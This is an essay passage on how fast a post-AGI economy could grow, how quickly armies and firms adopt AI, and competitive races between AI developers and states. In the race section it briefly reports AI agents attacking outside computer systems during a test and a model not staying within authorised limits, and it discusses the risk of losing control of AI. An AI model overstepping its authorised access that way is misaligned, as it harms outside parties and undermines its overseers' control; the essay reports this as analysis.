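With a delay of six months and *a* at 0.8, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59. Doubling *a* to 1.6 raises the rate only to 0.98, and doubling it again raises it to 1.51. Making machines cheaper therefore brings smaller and smaller proportional gains in growth unless construction also gets faster. The costs in Davidson and Hadshar's table fell over decades, while people tested and used each generation of products. Factories that doubled their output every few months might not learn as much from each doubling.

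In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit fly populations can double within days in good conditions and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think very advanced machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The estimate applies to the nanotechnology stage because smaller machines can often work faster. A fly shows that a complicated object can copy itself quickly, but it copies only itself and feeds on what other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to make everything it uses.

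### Computer chips

Readers of Binder's series suggested that the supply of advanced chips could be a bottleneck. One commenter thought doubling that supply every year with current technology might be difficult, although he still expected fairly fast growth overall. Chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, and extra money might not speed it up enough. TSMC took about 43 months to bring its first Arizona plant to volume production.

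Binder (djbinder on the forum) replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital in his model, even if computing is expensive, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more chip plants. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that his data might not show a bottleneck inside a broader industry. He also said growth could be considerably slower if computing cost a thousand times more than he assumed, though he expected the cost to fall soon.

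His reply is more convincing for a mature machine economy than for the transition to one. A small industry can still stop everything else if nothing can replace its product, as with the precision reducers used in robots. Building more chip plants in parallel also requires more chipmaking machines, which come from a few specialised suppliers.

How much chip supply would limit growth depends on how much computing each robot needs. Binder's central assumption is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, one estimate of what the human brain does. An eight-chip server can perform about 30 times that many, so running 20 million robots would take about 670,000 servers with 5.3 million chips. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range Binder quotes for the brain, the same robots would need more than 500 million chips. Chip production could then hold back growth for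 years, even with unlimited funding.

### Tasks and materials that stay scarce

Binder worries little about the last few tasks that resist automation because people freed from other work can do them, but this holds only if those people have or can learn the skills. Suppose the only remaining task is repairing chipmaking machines, each unit of output requires a fixed amount of it, and only a few thousand people can learn it. Output then stops growing once those people are fully occupied, however many others are free.

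Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, model production as a set of complementary tasks. Tasks that do not improve are "weak links", because progress on other tasks cannot fully make up for them. In a simple case, output follows the same formula as Amdahl's law. If machines do 95 per cent of the work, measured by its initial cost, and become a thousand times more productive while the other 5 per cent stays the same, total output rises less than twentyfold.

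According to Jones and Tonetti, if no more tasks had been automated in the American private business sector after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, because machines improve much faster than people do at a fixed task. Without this further automation, they explain, the tasks that improved slowly would have held back the rest.

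The result partly supports both sides. Automation has driven most of the measured progress since 1950, so automating everything could have a very large effect. But the gains from partial automation may be disappointing for a long time, because the remaining tasks are weak links that limit them. Full automation removes these weak links by assumption, and the finding does not indicate how soon that could happen.

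Materials can also limit growth. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, whom Binder cites, show that growth could become explosive if capital can easily substitute for labour, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Even with perfect robots, an input such as land would stay fixed. If land accounted for a constant 5 per cent of costs, a thousandfold increase in everything else would reduce the output of each machine by about 30 per cent, which would slow growth but not stop it. If land's share of costs kept rising, growth would slow much sooner. Binder's detailed figures for metals and energy are more informative than a general argument about scarcity, at least for the first few doublings.

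### Technology or economics?

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, forecast in 2024 that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks in the economy that he expected AI to take over profitably, about 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 per cent. This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent, and extra investment adds a little more. Binder objects that the forecast essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. If AI can do every task, the calculation no longer applies, so Acemoglu and Binder disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

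The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, while GDP weights goods by what people pay for them. If machine-made goods became extremely cheap and people spent most of their income on live music and human childcare, GDP might grow slowly while steel output doubled every year. Economists call the rising relative price of such services cost disease. Binder accepts that this would happen, but points out that it doesn't stop anyone from building factories.

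*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, criticises the theory that more minds and machines keep producing enough new ideas to accelerate growth. This economic objection is serious for forecasts in which each doubling comes faster than the last, but it does not affect Binder's basic calculation, which assumes no new ideas after full automation.

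Binder concludes that forecasts of slow growth are implicitly predictions that full automation won't happen, and are therefore claims about technology. That is a fair description of Acemoglu's forecast. Whether robots can repair chipmaking machines, how much computing they need and how long they last are also questions for engineers. But Binder's results depend heavily on choices about consumption, and economists have good reason to ask who would invest half of all output and whether workers freed by automation could do the remaining jobs. Binder expects slow adoption to delay growth by only a few years. He thinks regulation would also slow growth but could hardly stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

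Vasco Grilo objected, in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo 2026), that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is sound, because an input-output table can show how much steel goes into a machine but not when a robot will be able to do a machinist's job.

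## How fast users can adopt what is produced

A robot that could do a machinist's job would add nothing to output until a factory put it to work. Similarly, to use 10,000 new drones, an army has to train pilots, stock batteries and spare parts, decide which units will carry the drones, and write rules on who may order a strike. Commanders also have to trust the drones enough to plan around them. Official figures tend to record deliveries rather than use, because use is harder to measure.

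Money speeds up some parts of adoption, but the pace of training also depends on how soon graduates can become instructors. Suppose an army needs 10,000 pilots and has 100 instructors, each of whom can train ten people every three months. Training them all takes two and a half years. If one graduate in ten becomes an instructor immediately, the number of instructors doubles every three months and the army has its pilots within a year. If new instructors first need a year of flying experience, training the pilots takes two years.

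### Electric motors in American factories

American factories took about four decades to make full use of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove each machine through overhead shafts and leather belts. Power stations were selling electricity by 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery. Their share passed half around 1920 and reached 78 per cent in 1929, according to the historian Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

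At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new layout, often a new building, and engineers who knew how to design both. Few owners wanted to scrap a steam-powered plant that still made money.

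In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors on individual machines. This is a statistical association, and owners also had other reasons to rebuild their factories, such as cheaper power and more expensive labour. Still, a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who bought one big motor and kept the old factory layout.

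### What sets the pace of adoption

Political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on its cost and how much the organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons cost so much that few states have them, but an army can add them without extensive reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights, so young groups adopted it while older ones such as the Basque organisation ETA did not. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require extensive reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan overtook it.

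Small drones cost little but require a lot of reorganisation, so Horowitz's theory implies that a large defence budget gives little advantage in adopting them. Horowitz argues that organisations adapt more easily if they are young, spend money on experiments and define their purpose broadly.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, looks at whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through many industries, even if another country invented it. This depends more on having many ordinary engineers than a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and pulled ahead. Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions,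 and the process he describes took decades. A government with two years to prepare for war mostly has to use the engineers it already has.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly because safety limits the pace wherever mistakes are costly, and organisations and institutions limit it elsewhere. One of their examples is a program from Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it when a 2021 University of Michigan study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A hospital that had installed the program quickly would have had to withdraw it or teach its doctors to ignore it.

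Binder replies that AI able to do all human cognitive work would enter the economy more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A newly hired engineer reads the firm's documents, asks questions and adapts to its ways of working, so the firm doesn't need to rebuild its offices first. Binder also points out that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

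The comparison is good for office work, if AI reaches that level. AI might even do better than a human recruit, since a firm could copy a system that had learned the job. But skilled recruits also face delays. A surgeon who moves abroad may need years to obtain a licence, and a new employee can seldom sign contracts in the first week. Today's systems still need people to reorganise work around them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits them better. The two sides disagree mainly about whether future AI will be able to do that reorganising itself.

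Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", because the arrival date of such AI is uncertain by decades. A delay need not change the later growth rate, but it reduces how much an economy has produced by any given date. If output doubles every year, a delay of *d* years multiplies it by 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, so a three-year delay leaves output an eighth as large at every date until growth slows. In a war or a close rivalry, that could decide the outcome. Binder himself calculates that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

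### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon set out to show that it could adopt weapons quickly without a war. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised that an initiative called Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and elsewhere within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger forces.

By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of Replicator systems, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) the same. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). If "hundreds" means at most 900 and the goal of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, Replicator reached less than half of its goal by the deadline. MeriTalk reports that thousands more systems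 were on contract.

*Move Fast and Scale* is an insider account of Replicator by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. They say that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, and that they don't know whether it met its goal on time. Both have an interest in its reputation, but they are frank about the obstacles.

The early decisions were quick. Hicks approved the first systems about four months after the launch, and troops received some of them the following spring. They included existing drones, such as the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, had advised that enough systems would be technically ready within two years. Hicks and the military's second-ranking officer also chaired regular meetings of every office that had to approve a programme. Before that, any of these offices could stop a programme, but none could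 approve it alone.

Funding was harder to speed up because Congress controls it. Replicator needed about $1 billion over two years, a tiny part of the defence budget, and Hicks planned to get the money through the normal budget process. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon had to get permission to move money from other accounts.

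According to press reports in September 2025, the military struggled to work out how to use some of the systems that did arrive, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. The Congressional Research Service lists as open questions how many people it takes to operate thousands of drones, how to train operators, and whether the services need new drone branches. Horowitz's theory would have predicted this problem, since a system's technical readiness is a poor guide to how much an organisation must change to use it.

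The MRAP armoured truck, which Hicks and Sherman compare with Replicator, was easier to adopt because soldiers could drive it on patrols they were already making. To use a group of drones that share targets, commanders have to plan operations differently.

Replicator's supporters argue that its main achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from their own reading of the budget lines, that a 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the same kinds of system. The American commander in the Pacific said in December 2025 that his forces were using Replicator in live exercises, which is a better sign of adoption than the number of drones delivered.

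### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that made adoption a target. *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, from GovCIO Media & Research, quotes the memo as saying "Speed wins". Managers must track how quickly and widely their staff adopt AI. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless that requirement is written into law. According to Air University, Hegseth said he would treat obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as operational risks. The strategy also set up seven leading projects, with first demonstrations due within six months, according to Perez.

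The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025, shortly before the strategy. Officials have since given these figures:

| Date in 2026 | Number of people | What the official count covers |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1.2 million | separate users |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million | people "using AI every day" |
| Late June | over 1.6 million | everyone who had ever used the site |
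| September | over 1.7 million | everyone who had used it since launch |
| Late September | over 2 million | users in one week |

The April figure comes from DefenseScoop (2026). The claim of daily use comes from a speech by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June. That claim is hard to believe. Two weeks later, the Department of War (2026) reported that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the site, with "tens of millions" of prompts in six months. If 1.5 million people each typed one prompt a day, they would produce 45 million a month. Even a six-month total of 90 million would average only 56 prompts per person.

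The September figures are also hard to reconcile. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gives 1.7 million users, while *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives more than 2 million. The site added ChatGPT and Grok that month, which may have attracted new users, or the two counts may use different definitions.

Even the cautious figures show very fast growth. Michael put the number of AI users at 80,000 in December 2025 and blamed unclear rules, saying people didn't know where to find the tools or what they were allowed to do with them. Once the Pentagon gave clear permission and access, more than a million people tried AI within about four months.

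It is less clear how much AI has changed users' work. The Pentagon says that AI has cut many tasks from months to days, but it has not published a systematic comparison. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes specific cases from November 2026. In one, a small team worked in a tent with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an AI agent that cut one of their procedures from 100 hours to 15. The team then trained some of the officers to spread the tool. The figures are the team leader's own, but this method deals with reorganising the work, which giving users a login does not. It is slow, because the team can work with only a few units at a time.

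The Pentagon's AI-acceleration strategy was its third in four years for faster AI adoption, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and it repeated a four-year-old instruction to share data across the department. In one meeting, a board can waive the rule that keeps two databases apart, but someone then has to find out what each column means, correct the errors and keep the combined database up to date.

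### China's targets

The Chinese government also sets targets for adoption. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the use of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 in six areas, including industry. The plan doesn't explain how officials will calculate these percentages. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing calls for 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 model applications by 2027. These are easier to count, but a factory can set up a model application and rarely use it.

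Independent measures are much lower, though they cover different things. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions to public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 per cent of the Python functions contributed by American programmers and about 12 per cent of those contributed by Chinese programmers. The American lead was shrinking. Many Chinese programmers use other sites, and Chinese AI models have improved a lot since, so the gap may be smaller now.

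China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft estimated from its own data that only about 16 per cent of working-age people in China used it in the second half of that year, compared with 28 per cent in the United States. Microsoft has limited data on the use of Chinese services, and the official survey may count people who tried a chatbot once.

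None of these figures measures AI use in factories. China's robot installations are better evidence for factories, and they show that its manufacturers adopt new machinery quickly when it is profitable. Local officials who have to report 70 per cent adoption will be tempted to count any use of AI, however minor. The Pentagon's managers may be too, now that adoption rates are one of their performance measures.

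### American firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Two years later, nearly 10 per cent said so. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. Over the next eight months, the figure for the new question rose to about 22 per cent.

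New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual formula for the share of users at time *t* is:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_{1/2})}}$$

Here *t*<sub>1/2</sub> is the date when half have adopted, and *k* sets the speed. A rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months gives a *k* of about 0.37 a year, so half of American firms would use AI around the end of 2029. Rounding in the survey figures could move that date by about a year either way. For electric motors between 1899 and 1929, *k* was about 0.14. By this measure AI is spreading more than twice as fast, but the comparison overstates the difference because the electricity figures measure how much machinery ran on motors, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses a chatbot to draft letters.

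### More code, few more releases

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 GitHub projects, estimated that 16 to 23 per cent showed detectable use of coding agents only months after the first such tools appeared. Software is therefore a good place to see what happens to output after adoption.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own. For developers who used all three, activity multiplied as follows:

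| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3-fold |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still do much of the later work. Someone has to read the new code, check that it works with the rest, and decide whether it is ready for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on code *X* and human review *H*, both starting at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

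$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and review stays the same, finished output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. If the firm also doubles its review capacity, output more than doubles. The equal weights on code and review are only illustrative, but the comparison shows why a firm in this position should spend its next dollar on review, whether by people or by AI that reviewers trust.

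Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study excludes software that companies write for their own use, which employers can tell staff to use. Demirer and colleagues also can't rule out that developers adopt AI just as they start a busy project, although the developers' earlier activity showed no sign of this.

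Factories and armies have more steps that need people than software does, and a faulty weapon is harder to correct than a faulty app. The 30 per cent gain in releases doesn't apply directly to them, but the same pattern is likely.

### What urgency can shorten

Urgency shortens delays most when people are waiting for a decision. GenAI.mil grew quickly once the rules were clear, and Replicator chose its first drones in four months. Funding can also come quickly, but only if the people who control it feel the same urgency. Congress gave the MRAP programme almost unlimited money while soldiers were dying from roadside bombs, but two years of late budgets held Replicator back.

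Orders from the top do much less to build skills or bring about reorganisation in peacetime. War speeds up both because failures become obvious within days. Ukraine set up a separate drone branch of its armed forces in 2024, and it rewards units for confirmed hits with points they can spend on more drones, so pilots learn what works and buy more of it. A peacetime army can imitate some of this with frequent, realistic exercises, which is one reason the Pacific command's live exercises matter.

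AI could also reduce the training that a new weapon requires. If software let one operator control ten drones, the army with 10,000 drones would need 1,000 pilots instead of 10,000, and its 100 instructors could train them in three months. But commanders would have to trust the software, and Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force. To be 95 per cent confident that the software fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure. That takes a month at 100 flights a day, and a government in a hurry can shorten it by paying for more aircraft and test ranges. An update that changes how the drones choose targets might require the testers to start again.

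## Rivalry between AI developers and between states

An army that has to restart its tests after every software update can save time by skipping them, and is more likely to do so if a rival is about to field the same weapon. AI developers are also tempted to skip tests when a competitor is close to releasing a better model.

Suppose officials value winning a race safely at 100, a rival's safe victory at 70 and a disaster at 0. If they expect the rival to succeed safely, waiting is worth 70, so they would accept up to a 30 per cent risk of disaster to win. If they think the rival's project has a 20 per cent chance of disaster, waiting is worth 56, and they would accept a risk of up to 44 per cent. Even officials who fear a disaster may therefore accept more risk if they think their rival is careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could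 lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Safety therefore slows a team down, and complete safety lowers its score by one point.

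The larger *μ* is, the less skimping on safety helps a team win. If *μ* is 10, one point seldom decides the race. If it is 0.5, a reckless team beats a fully careful one, however capable the careful team is.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. In the officials' example, *e* was 0.3. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own level of safety.

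If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut *ε* in safety raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

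When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its expected payoff. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so a leader with a small lead can take few precautions before overtaking it becomes the second team's better choice.

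There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster. Adding teams generally raises it too, but can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of capability (*μ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

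More surprisingly, teams in the model take fewer precautions when they know how capable they and their rivals are, which suggests that publishing progress could make a race more dangerous. This finding doesn't count against safety inspections, because it concerns knowledge of capability, while an inspector could reassure each team that the others were taking precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as simple, and some of its simplifications matter a lot. It has one round and one winner, and teams can't make agreements, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can respond to each other. Safety work always slows a team down in the model, but an AI system that ignores instructions is a worse product, so some safety work improves the product enough to make up for the delay. On the other hand, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but a real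 developer in third place could also have a serious accident.

An experiment with human players partly supports the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to two preregistered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move.

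In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Despite the paper's title, the effect of falling behind was less certain. It was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models but not in the other. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that harms everyone.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

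*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how long an AI race takes. In the model, three developers divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, competing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they instead agreed on the share that maximised their joint payoff, they would cut capability research almost to zero, finish in 69 months and face a risk of about 6 per cent.

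If only one developer cuts its research that far, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Requiring every developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the risk only to 54 per cent if they may still race.

These numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that competition is this strong, but it does explain why a developer that believes it is in such a race would want a rule that also binds its rivals.

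Gan also finds that if every developer published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. The earlier result about information differs because teams in the 2013 model only learn how strong their rivals are, whereas developers in Gan's model gain that strength themselves. Real companies, however, publish late and keep much of their research secret.

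### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Evidence suggests that rivalry has weakened precautions. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter tests were not necessarily worse. OpenAI's written safety framework is clearer evidence, because the company revised it the same month to allow itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

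In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new policy resembles the formula *s* = *Δ*/*e*, in which the leader's precautions depend on its lead.

Both companies nevertheless slowed down later that year. After AI agents at OpenAI attacked outside computer systems during a test, the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreements to slow down existed at that point. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October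 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI later said that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies had called for slower progress, and Amodei adopted the phrase that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, but neither endorsed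 the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to at least January. OpenAI called for guardrails the same day, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, although smaller research projects continue.

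In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. The pause seems less substantial given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.7 times as much progress in a year as before.

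Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research that makes later models more capable, although Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News, though a broker had also just recommended them.

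The companies gave something up by pausing, which does not fit well with a race in which every developer cuts corners until somebody wins. The pauses also followed incidents and rapid progress that made the danger seem greater, whereas the 2013 model keeps the danger fixed. But the companies still behaved like competitors. Anthropic chose a shorter waiting period for itself than the one it wanted for the whole industry, and both companies asked for rules that would bind their rivals. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example still requires it to stay near the front, which pushes others to go faster.

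An agreement between companies on a slower pace could count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked American lawmakers whether it would be allowed, UA.News reports. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that covers risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on self-improving AI and on the pace of the most advanced models. OpenAI proposes capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as safety methods improve, but it has not explained who would enforce this.

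### Washington and Beijing

The American government has been more willing to check AI models than to slow their development. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, according to Siegler. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

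Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Beijing had some reason to suspect this, since Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while the two countries cooperate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects a complete halt, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

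The two governments agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for such a limit.

### What a two-year industrial lead is worth

States may also race to automate industry. The fourfold advantage that Binder attributes to a two-year head start is a special case. If the leader starts with output *B*<sub>1</sub>, its rival with *B*<sub>2</sub>, the lead is *d* years and both double every *T* years, the leader's output relative to the rival's is:

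$$R = \frac{B_1}{B_2} \times 2^{d/T}$$

This gives a factor of 4 only if the countries start with equal output and *T* is one year. If a switch to clean electricity lengthened the doubling time to 20 months, the same lead would give a factor of 2.3.

The advantage also takes years to appear, because ordinary industry has to build the first automated factories. Suppose two equal economies each invest 13 per cent of their output in an automated sector that can double yearly, and one starts two years earlier. With capital worth three years' output, the earlier formula for the transition gives:

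| Years since the leader started | Leader's total output relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 |

A military planner would worry sooner than the table suggests, because much of the leader's new output could go into weapons. After two years, that new output equals 19 per cent of the leader's original economy, nearly twice manufacturing's current share of American output.

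A rival's larger manufacturing base can cancel a lead in automation. In 2024 Chinese manufacturers added about $4.7 trillion of value, 1.6 times the roughly $2.9 trillion added by American ones. If manufacturing output doubled every year in both countries, the United States would need to start eight months earlier to draw level. If its lead in AI of 6 to 12 months became an equal lead in automation, its output would be between 12 per cent below China's and 25 per cent above it. Dollar values probably understate China's advantage in heavy industry. China makes about 1,000 million tonnes of steel a year and the United States about 80 million, and closing that gap would take more than three and a half years of yearly doubling.

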